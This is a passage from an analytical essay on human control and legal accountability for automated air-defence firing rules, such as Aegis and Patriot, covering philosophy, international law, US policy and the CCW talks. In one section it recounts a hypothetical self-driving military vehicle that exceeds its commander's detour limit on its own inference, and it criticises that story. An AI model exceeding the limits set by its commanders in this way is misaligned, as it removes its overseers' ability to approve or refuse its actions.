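The list is practical, but it sets no thresholds, so two navies could accept it and still disagree about whether nine seconds is long enough for a timely intervention.

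In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in design or operation who is able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

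Suppose a captain's reason for shooting is that an object is about to hit the ship. A system that tracks this reason would hold its fire if the object were a friendly jet instead. The system can meet either condition without anyone at the console, and having someone there does not guarantee that it meets them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that no single level of control suits every weapon and every use. In every case, however, they want people to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, remain legally answerable, and, as moral agents, make the decisions that affect life and property. Under their model, the stricter levels apply by default because nobody can fully predict how these weapons will behave. A lower level is acceptable only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement.

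Participants in the debate often describe levels of human control using a five-step scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It resembles a shortened version of the ten-level automation scale and ranges from people deliberating about each target to people taking no part.

The United States prefers to speak of "judgment". Since 2012 its defence department has required weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A commander can exercise judgment once, hours before a shot, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence. American officials have also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than manual control. The requirement allows for differences between weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's model does, but the department judges what is appropriate in its own systems, so it is hard to say what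 would violate the requirement.

### The argument for control in advance

Defenders of encoded doctrine can argue that by writing and activating a firing rule, a crew decides in advance what the ship will shoot at. On this view, the computer then carries out the crew's decision, much as a shell carries out a gunner's decision after it is fired.

The philosopher Kate Devitt develops a version of this idea in *Meaningful human command* (2023), comparing it to an advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon, with expert advice and enough time to think. For fast weapons, trainers would slow the action in simulation so that the commander could work through each decision. The commander would also have to plan for inaction, including cases in which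 the system should act but does not.

For a firing rule to amount to human control in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The authors foresaw the relevant cases.
2. The code carries their intent.
3. Conditions when the rule is active match those they assumed.
4. Someone can suspend the rule in time.

### Foreseeing the relevant cases

Devitt cites a 2020 review by the physician R. Sean Morrison, which reports that advance care directives have often failed to affect the outcomes that matter because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover what actually happens. She warns militaries to take this seriously, since war is at least as unpredictable as illness. But she argues that a machine is simpler than a patient because its designers can restrict it to a few functions and it will not change its mind about its instructions.

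Defenders have a better reply, which is that if a system acts only when an object meets every condition, the people who write its rules need to foresee only the harmless objects that could meet them all, not every object that might appear. For a narrow rule, there may be very few of these. The Patriot criteria that matched the Tornado, by contrast, were broad.

Bode and Watts note that narrow criteria fail to match missiles that fly a little differently from what the people who wrote the criteria expected. Writers who know little about the enemy's weapons must either widen the criteria or accept that more missiles will go unmatched. They are likely to know least at the start of a war, before crews have recorded any engagements.

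### Carrying the intent into code

A firing rule uses measurable proxies for hostile intent, and even a good proxy may reflect the intentions of people other than the commanders who rely on it. In 2003, commanders used Patriot's automatic mode with many friendly aircraft in the sky, but its logic came from the Safeguard nuclear defence system, which was built for a different problem.

Defenders can fairly reply that human subordinates also misread orders. Code at least gives the same result each time, and people can inspect it. Devitt adds that explicit terms help a legal review after an incident, because investigators can compare what the system did with what the commander authorised. But consistency also means that an error in a rule the whole fleet uses can appear on every ship at once, whereas one officer's misunderstanding may stay on one ship.

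Devitt's comparison also implies that whoever activates the rule must know the relevant facts. A patient's directive may be invalid if doctors gave the patient misleading or incomplete information. Similarly, she argues, a commander who has received only part of the relevant facts has not chosen freely enough to be morally responsible for the choice. An officer who selected Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 without hearing about its known misclassifications would therefore not have given a valid directive, even if the code matched the written specification exactly.

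The comparison has another weakness. A patient's directive has authority largely because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a firing rule can kill a returning pilot who never agreed to it. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders do not put themselves at risk, and answers that they face moral injury and legal responsibility if things go wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but their authority over the pilot's life must come from another source, such as military law.

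### When conditions no longer match

People who write engagement rules make assumptions about traffic, equipment and orders, any of which can change while a rule is active. The usual remedy is to limit where, for how long and against what the system may fire. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) includes such limits among the practical elements of human control. A short activation leaves less time for conditions to change, and an area without civil traffic contains fewer harmless objects that could match the rule.

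Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Bode and Watts report that the campaign reasoned that these systems work within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. The concession carries some weight because the campaign has no interest in excusing weapons.

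Bode and Watts also mention limiting the number of targets a system can engage before a person next intervenes. If a crew capped a rule at two engagements, a faulty condition in the rule could destroy at most two aircraft before someone checked it. But in a real raid, the ship would need a person to act against the third missile.

None of these limits helps if the crew is already mistaken when it activates the rule. Gettysburg's crew did not know that its IFF was failing. A rule that relied on IFF replies would have been unsafe from the start, and a ten-minute limit would only have shortened the danger. The crew would also have needed to check the equipment before activating the rule, for example by challenging a friendly aircraft whose position it knew.

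### Suspending the rule in time

If suspending the rule means vetoing a shot, a person often has too little time to deliberate. Bode and Watts report that several close-in systems, including Goalkeeper, Crotale and Pantsir-S1, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode.

Defenders can answer that a person may suspend the rule before any object meets it. That person then has from the change in conditions until the first harmless object that would trigger a launch arrives. In a hypothetical case, air controllers tell a ship that a friendly aircraft will enter the rule's area in ten minutes. The crew needs one minute to deactivate the rule, so it has nine minutes to spare, whereas it would have only seconds to veto a launch once the aircraft had entered.

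Suspension works only when someone notices the change and knows which rule it affects. If a returning aircraft's transponder fails without warning during the approach, the crew won't know to suspend the automatic defence. Suspension also leaves the ship without that defence for a while, and an enemy may use that time to send missiles in behind the aircraft.

Devitt intends her directives for periods in which people cannot communicate with the system or intervene. Her proposal therefore cannot rely on suspension and depends entirely on foresight, accurate code and stable conditions. The case for control through advance programming is stronger for a warship or a Patriot battery, which normally has its crew beside the weapon, than for an underwater drone that is out of contact for weeks.

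### Bode and Watts's case against it

Bode and Watts argue that limits set in advance are not enough for meaningful human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 for short-range defence, 11 for defending a wider area and 6 against ballistic missiles. They also examined five shootdowns in detail, including Flight 655, Flight 752 and the two Patriot fratricides.

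Bode and Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. Operators often cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast and complex. Militaries have also handed more tasks to machines over several decades through a series of modest upgrades, so "control" now means less than it did. They think this practice has created a lower standard that no government announced, and that this lower standard could undermine the treaty talks if negotiators assume that existing systems already meet the standard they are trying to define.

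The word "authorise" can mean very little. In an official statement to the British Parliament in 2014, Lord Astor of Hever said that even for Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Phalanx can fire by itself in automatic mode. For that mode, the statement is true only if switching it on counts as authorising every shot that follows. The argument for control in advance makes the same assumption.

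Bode and Watts argue that to control a specific targeting decision, an operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output. The operator should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's view that people must deliberate about the target before "any and every attack". If each launch is an attack, no automatic firing rule can meet that requirement, however carefully it is written.

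The shootdowns that Bode and Watts examine provide several good counterexamples to the idea that human approval guarantees control, and one would be enough to refute it. But Bode and Watts chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often an operator's role is only nominal.

These cases are also mixed evidence about automation. The crew of the Vincennes decided to fire, and Bode and Watts think the unit that shot down Flight 752 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have met the software's criteria for a cruise missile. Such cases show that human approval can fail, but not that a machine had taken the decision away from people.

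The catalogue is weaker evidence of a decline over time. Its open sources seldom show which modes crews use, and Bode and Watts call the entries indicative. A proper test would compare what operators did in, for example, 1985 and 2020, but those records are mostly secret.

One of their two proxies for automation, the system's response time, can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that an incoming missile leaves 30 seconds for the whole engagement and the machine takes 10 of them. An upgrade that cuts the machine's share to 6 seconds gives a crew in semi-automatic mode 24 seconds to decide instead of 20. In automatic mode, the same upgrade may leave the crew less time to veto. We therefore cannot infer much about human control from a system's speed unless we also know the mode.

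Other changes have increased human control. The maker of the Crotale system says an infrared camera now lets operators see what kind of object they are dealing with, which radar could not show them. After 2003, the US Air Force took over the approval of Patriot shots. A gradual decline in human control is still plausible because missiles have become much faster, but the catalogue does not show that it happened everywhere.

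Bode and Watts make the strongest claim, calling the interaction between operator and machine the "decisive" part of meaningful human control. The loss of the Tornado counts against this, because either better-informed operators or tighter criteria that someone had written months earlier might have saved the aircraft.

### Three test cases

Three cases make the accounts easier to compare. The first two involve a rule like the one the hypothetical captain studied for an hour, for firing automatically at objects flying towards the ship faster than 600 metres a second and below 50 metres. In the first case, a captain activates the rule for ten minutes over open sea with no civil traffic. In the second, the captain leaves it on for a month near an air route. In the third, an operator must approve each shot but sees only the word "hostile" on the screen.

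The verdicts in the table are inferences from each account, since its authors did not discuss these cases.

| Account | Ten minutes over open sea | A month near an air route | Approval from a label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Probably met, if the crew can suspend the rule | Not met once the captain's information is out of date | Not met, because the operator lacks awareness |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably met | Tracking becomes doubtful | Depends on the rule that produces the label |
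| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Met only if states have agreed on an exception | Very unlikely to qualify as an exception | Not met, because the operator is no fail-safe |
| "Appropriate" judgment | Probably met | Hard to defend | Unclear |
| Bode and Watts | Doubtful, because nobody can question a shot in time | Not met | Not met |

The ten-minute rule is the best case for control in advance. Almost nothing except a missile flies that low and that fast, and the captain can find out beforehand whether any friendly missiles will cross the area. Bode and Watts's conditions still count against it, because the operator cannot question a particular engagement in the few seconds available. But insisting on those conditions here would mean giving up the automatic defence, which seems unlikely to protect anyone. The conditions are much better suited to weapons that might hit an aircraft.

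Airliners are too slow to meet the rule, however long it stays on. The danger comes from errors, such as a false track near an airliner that draws an interceptor towards it, as may have happened to the F/A-18 near Karbala. Suppose that the chance of such an error is 1 in a million in any ten minutes over open sea and 1 in 20,000 near the air route. These are invented figures, and the calculation treats each period as independent. A 30-day month contains 4,320 periods of ten minutes, so the probability of at least one error is

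1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^4,320 ≈ 19 per cent.

Over open sea, the same month would give about 0.4 per cent. The rule is worded identically in each calculation, so nobody could tell from the wording alone how much control the captain has.

The officers on duty also change over the month's 180 four-hour watches, and most will not have taken part in the captain's decision. A ceasefire or a new flight corridor may take effect in the third week. A landmine is an extreme case of the same problem because it applies one simple rule about pressure long after the soldiers who laid it have left.

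The navy could make the rule expire after each watch unless the next officer renews it. Officers would then have 180 occasions to check whether conditions still match, but they might come to renew the rule without checking. Devitt notes a similar worry about medical and legal decisions that become a "box ticking ritual". She says a patient's directive carries more weight after sustained discussion with doctors than after a single conversation.

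The operator who sees only the label has the highest formal level of control of the three but contributes the least judgement. If 100 tracks carry the label "hostile" and 10 of them are friendly, all 100 look the same on the screen. Without more information, even a careful operator can do no better than choose at random which tracks to reject. Rejecting 20 will on average spare 2 friendly aircraft and let 18 attackers through.

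This operator can still stop the system from firing. If a radio call warns that friendly jets are returning, the operator can refuse every shot until someone works out which aircraft are friendly. Otherwise, the system has only as much human control as the people who wrote the labelling rule gave it. Under the tracking and tracing account, the verdict therefore depends on whether the rule responds to the right reasons and whether the people who wrote it understand its effects. If the rule is bad, requiring the operator's approval does not fix it.

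### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the standard of meaningful human control, which they think conflicts with the purpose of an autonomous system. They argue that constant oversight needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. Their alternative builds on mission command and would let a machine take the subordinate's role. In mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army, commanders state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

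Hepworth and colleagues take the term from Devitt but change the idea. Devitt's directive lists bounded actions that the commander has studied beforehand, so it closely resembles a doctrine statement. Hepworth and colleagues instead want the machine to interpret the commander's intent and show "disciplined initiative" when something unexpected happens.

Hepworth and colleagues' objection applies mainly to a narrow version of meaningful human control, which they define as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Roff and Moyes require only the potential to intervene in time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a supervisor at all. Hepworth and colleagues also note that the UN expert group had already moved on to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

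The proposal also does little to help the case for encoded doctrine. Hepworth and colleagues call greater machine autonomy a necessary condition, and say that a robot limited to a few actions in very constrained settings offers a commander little. An Aegis firing rule fits that description, and its constraints make it defensible in the ten-minute case.

The only test of the idea is a story written by Hepworth and colleagues, in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a self-driving vehicle. He tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, of any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues wrote the vehicle to make the right choice, yet they rely partly on this story to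 raise an earlier researcher's assessment of four principles of mission command, including initiative, from "yes and no" to "yes" for machines.

A weapon that behaved in the same way would be alarming. The vehicle exceeded its commander's limit because it inferred that he would want it to, and he could have ordered it back if he had disagreed. If an air defence system made a similar inference and exceeded its written limits by firing at an aircraft, its message would reach the commander too late for him to approve or refuse the shot.

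## What law and official policy require

A commander who activates a firing rule in wartime has legal duties, whatever meaningful human control turns out to require. The most detailed are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

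Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a missile defence crew that fires an interceptor is carrying out an attack. However, the same article applies the rules on attack mainly to fighting that may affect civilians on land. The rules clearly cover a Patriot battery defending a town. Customary law, which imposes similar main duties, mostly governs a cruiser firing at an aircraft far out at sea.

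These duties apply only in armed conflict. In peacetime, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

### The duties of attack and a rule written in advance

The principle of distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An incoming missile qualifies by nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives this difference as a reason to restrict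 autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles and warships, whose status doesn't change between activation and strike.

A firing rule, however, tests speed and altitude rather than legal status, and an airliner may meet those criteria. The Protocol sets no percentage of certainty, but the mix of traffic still matters because it affects how often a hostile label is right. In the earlier classifier example, most hostile labels were wrong on a quiet patrol, but nearly all were right when half the tracks were hostile. Firing on the label alone would be very hard to defend in the first case and much easier in the second, so the same rule might be lawful during a raid but unlawful on a quiet patrol.

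The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object with a normally civilian purpose is not being used for military action. This rule doesn't fit radar tracks well, because a crew usually doubts what the object is, not how somebody is using it. The 1988 order to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" made the opposite presumption. Such a label does little harm if the crew uses it only to decide which tracks to watch, but if a firing rule accepts the label as a condition, doubt about a track counts in favor of shooting.

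Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This covers harm beyond the target, such as wreckage falling on a street, while hitting the wrong target is mainly a matter of distinction and precautions. Suppose a battery has a rule to shoot down any drone approaching a fuel depot. The wreckage would probably hurt nobody if it fell on fields, but it might kill ten people in a crowded market to save a nearly empty tank. An officer approving a single shot could weigh this, but the rule has no condition for the market or the fuel level. Its writers must therefore consider the worst place and time at which the battery could fire, or add a condition that prevents interceptions over the town.

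Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. With nine seconds left, almost no checking is feasible. An hour before activating the rule, a captain can obtain flight schedules, test the IFF and consult a lawyer, whom the Protocol requires states to make available to commanders when necessary. Automation therefore shifts much of the duty to when people write and activate the rule. Otherwise a commander could escape the duty to check by choosing a mode that leaves no time for it.

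The duty to cancel an attack cannot be met before activation in the same way, because it depends on what people learn afterward. If nobody is watching, no reason to cancel can become apparent to anyone. This is a legal reason to keep an informed person on watch with the means to stop a shot, even when the system can operate unattended.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) combines these duties into one test. Because users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will strike or when, they must assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole period of activation. The ICRC asks them to account for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. If the test also covered freak errors, it would rule out almost any weapon, since some such error is always possible. An airliner descending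 towards a known airport is foreseeable, so the five-condition rule in the worked example would be hard to justify near an airport. The captain's ten-minute rule over open sea could probably pass.

The law of attack protects friendly pilots much less than it protects civilians, since the duty of distinction exists mainly to protect civilians. An engagement rule that repeatedly caused friendly jets to be shot down could be a military disaster without clearly violating that duty. The Tornado's crew depended on the coalition's rules of engagement and procedures for protection.

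### Whether a changed rule needs a new legal review

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

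Article 36 does not settle whether changing a weapon's rules makes it a new weapon. The case for another review is strongest when the change affects what the weapon will hit. In the earlier example, lowering the speed limit turned 34 harmless aircraft into targets in one day, without the crew changing any code. A lawyer who approved the old setting would have had no reason to consider whether the weapon might target helicopters.

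On the other hand, setting a limit is like aiming a gun, which nobody regards as creating a new weapon. Reviewers who approved a system with adjustable limits arguably approved every value those limits can take. Fully reviewing each change would also be unworkable at the pace of the Red Sea campaign.

A state could avoid most of the difficulty by reviewing a range of settings. For example, with invented numbers, lawyers might approve any minimum speed above 250 metres a second but require another review for anything lower. A retrained classifier would need different treatment because reviewers can't read its criteria as a range of settings. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it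 is expected to have. The speed change would probably meet that test, though the draft doesn't define "significant" and leaves each state to apply it.

### US Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific about human control than the Protocol. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Auto-Special is autonomous, while Auto SM, which leaves firing to the crew, is semi-autonomous.

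The crew's writing of the conditions for Auto-Special should not be read as selecting a "specific target group". If it were, nearly any weapon with a programmed target description would be semi-autonomous, and hardly any would be in the supervised autonomous category. As Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves for the operator must be made by a person.

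The directive requires appropriate human judgement for both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but it does not set a minimum time or a fixed role for the operator. It also requires realistic testing, legal review and, after software changes, regression tests to check that functions that worked before still work. A system must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or seek further input from an operator.

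Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that provide local defence of crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A saturation attack is one with more missiles than the defence can comfortably handle. An Auto-Special rule that protects only its own ship fits the exemption closely. It is less clear whether "local" covers a cruiser defending a carrier 20 kilometres away, or a Patriot battery defending a city.

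The exemption is sensible in that these systems have crews beside them and little time to respond. Yet the Patriot system that shot down the F/A-18 also had a crew and was responding to a supposed ballistic missile. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review, but somebody outside the programme has one fewer chance to ask whether the crew could understand what the automatic mode would do.

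In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 directive as the latest version, so it was apparently not revised in 2025. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to be public. CSIS argues for a broader definition that treats the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. The broader definition would affect encoded doctrine more directly, since it could cover the rules that label and rank tracks.

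Congress may also put the human-judgement requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If the requirement becomes law, the Pentagon will need Congress to change it and can no longer do so just by rewriting its own directive.

### The talks in Geneva

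The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus. A UN (2026) transcript records that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The December 2025 draft, which the negotiators reworded several times before September, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target, so programming a weapon in advance does not take it out of the autonomous category. The draft neither names nor exempts existing air defences, but it allows for the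 "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so states could exempt them later.

According to a UN transcript, one delegation in the debate on the final definition supported a British proposal to keep the word "can". The definition would then naturally be read to cover a system that can fire by itself, even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Without that word, a state could argue that the definition covers Aegis only while an automatic firing rule is active.

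The draft would prohibit the use of any such weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by restricting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and by ensuring that people can deactivate the system in time. They should also take steps against automation bias. The ten-minute rule could satisfy nearly all of this, particularly with a cap on engagements. However, most of the practical measures are worded as things states "should" do, which is weaker than an obligation.

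Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that the December draft had dropped agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. By July 2026 the draft required all three, which the ICRC welcomed. But the ICRC objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Restoring that limit would barely restrict missile defence, because missiles are military objectives by nature, but it would also do little to protect an airliner that the system mistakes for a missile.

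The Convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to let the expert group recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. As of December 2026, therefore, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accept it.

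### Who wants what

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* during the expert group's March session. In November, Israel joined them in opposing a commitment to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control, according to a UN transcript.

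The United Kingdom has also relied on existing law, and in 2023 it joined the United States and others in proposing articles based on it. Since 2022, its published policy has been to oppose weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement can include design and programming, so this policy leaves considerable room for encoded doctrine.

China has supported the idea of banning a very narrow class of weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group described unacceptable systems as lethal, outside human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would not cover Auto-Special, which a crew can switch off. Press accounts of the November conference do not name China among the main opponents of binding rules.

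Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Supporters of regulation cite totals that measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the Convention. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument. The last figure is the largest partly because a state can support an instrument without agreeing that it should be binding. Under the Convention, one state's objection can block a proposal even if most states support it.

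The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, the treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use, and require effective human supervision. The ICRC counts close-in defences such as Phalanx as autonomous weapons when they select and engage targets on their own, but notes that militaries generally use them against missiles, under supervision and away from civilians. Its proposals would therefore permit much existing practice at sea. They would restrict a land battery near an air route much more, because the ICRC would allow these weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

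### Which texts bind

| Text | Legal force in December 2026 | Application to a rule like Auto-Special |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I duties of attack | Bind its parties; many also bind other states as customary law | Apply in armed conflict, with customary law governing most shots over open sea |
| Article 36 | Binds parties to the Protocol | Covers a new weapon system; unsettled for a changed rule |
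| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US defence department as internal policy | Covers it, but exempts local defence of a crewed ship from senior review |
| Expert group's elements | Not binding | Would probably cover it unless states exclude air defences |
| ICRC's treaty proposals | Not binding | Would allow it against missiles, within strict limits |
| Senate committee's draft | Binding only if enacted | Would probably require appropriate human judgement |

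The special limits on autonomous weapons would mostly not cover rules that only label tracks. The ICRC's definition excludes tools that help people decide, and the US directive allows a semi-autonomous system to identify and rank targets by itself as long as an operator selects the ones to engage. If a person approved the shot at the Tornado, as the evidence suggests, the engagement would count as semi-autonomous under the directive, even though the software made the misidentification. A state that wanted to avoid the restrictions on Auto-Special could do so by adding an approval button, without improving a poor identification rule.

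## Who is accountable when encoded doctrine fails

An approval button also gives investigators an obvious person to blame, the one who pressed it. If a rule triggers an engagement without human approval, there are more candidates, and choosing among them depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

People are causally responsible for a shootdown if it would not have happened without them. This covers many people, including whoever made Flight 655 leave 27 minutes late, and does not imply blame. Moral responsibility makes blame fair, and usually requires that people knew, or should have known, what might happen and that they could have acted differently.

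Disciplinary responsibility is a matter between officers and their service. A navy can remove a captain simply because it has lost confidence in him. Criminal responsibility requires a court to find that the defendant committed a defined offence, normally with a particular state of mind. Under the customary international law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if they exceed their orders. If that conduct broke one of the state's obligations, it owes reparation even if nobody has identified a guilty individual.

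### The people behind one automatic shot

| Person | What they are likely to know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rule | The threat and the traffic that the rule assumes | The conditions and limits, before release |
| Programmer | How the software handles those conditions, including missing data | The code and the warnings, usually months earlier |
| Approving authority | Test results and the faults that testers reported | Whether and where crews may use the rule |
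| Commander who activates it | Local traffic, current orders and the state of the equipment | Whether the rule is active, and often its limits |
| Operator on watch | What the screen and the radio reveal at that moment | Whether this shot goes ahead, if there is time |

One person may fill several of these roles, as when a ship's crew writes its own rule and the captain may be author, approver and activator. When the roles are separate, the programmer has plenty of time but must write the rule without knowing which aircraft will appear. The operator has the latest information and the least time to use it.

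An approving authority may also have little information of its own. The admiral in charge of US forces in the Gulf agreed by radio to Vincennes firing on Flight 655, after telling the ship to warn the aircraft first. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, he had no usable real-time data link, so he could not have checked what the ship told him. His approval made him part of the decision but added no independent check on the aircraft's identity.

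### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that a machine can cause a death for which it would be unfair to blame anybody. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowledge of the relevant facts and a real choice.
2. A machine's manual normally settles who has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
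3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither has enough control to answer for that behaviour, and nobody else does either.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He thought society would not give up such machines and would have to change its laws and moral practice instead.

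Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom to put on trial. His argument has five steps:

1. Fighting justly requires that it be possible to hold somebody responsible for the deaths in a war.
2. The programmer is not responsible. If the maker disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, the buyer accepted that risk, and in any case a weapon that learns may do things that the programmer could neither predict nor control.
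3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what an autonomous weapon does but do not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step by saying that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some wartime accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. The third step is more doubtful. We blame people who let a dangerous dog loose in a park even though they do not decide whom it bites. A commander might similarly be responsible for releasing an unpredictable weapon, even if not for the particular people it kills. Sparrow considers this reply and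 compares it to holding commanders responsible for artillery shells that land off target. He thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

Neither argument applies to an ordinary doctrine statement. Such a rule does not rewrite itself, so Matthias's third step fails. He writes that the programmer of a conventional program can rightly be held responsible for its misbehaviour, and that people can inspect and correct written rules. Sparrow likewise classes existing weapons with artillery. In the five-condition example, anyone could have worked out by hand that the rule would fire at the friendly jet.

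But even if somebody could have predicted a result, the captain may not have predicted it or had the means to. The captain may be able to read all five conditions without knowing how the latest software update smooths speed measurements. Matthias also argues that people may be unable to supervise even a machine that does not learn, because it may have better information than they do or work too fast on too many variables. Both reasons can apply to an air defence system in automatic mode. Sparrow similarly asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible for relying on a computer's friend-or-foe symbols if a symbol is wrong. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado was in much the same position.

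With written rules, accountability is usually hard to establish because the relevant knowledge is scattered among several people. Investigators can overcome this if they can find out who knew what. A learned classifier brings back some of the original responsibility gap. Wood and colleagues describe how developers of military decision aids have moved from writing rules to training software on data. But a classifier that stops learning before it goes to sea is easier to answer for than Matthias's lift, because testers can examine the same version that the crew will use.

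### Does the commander own the result?

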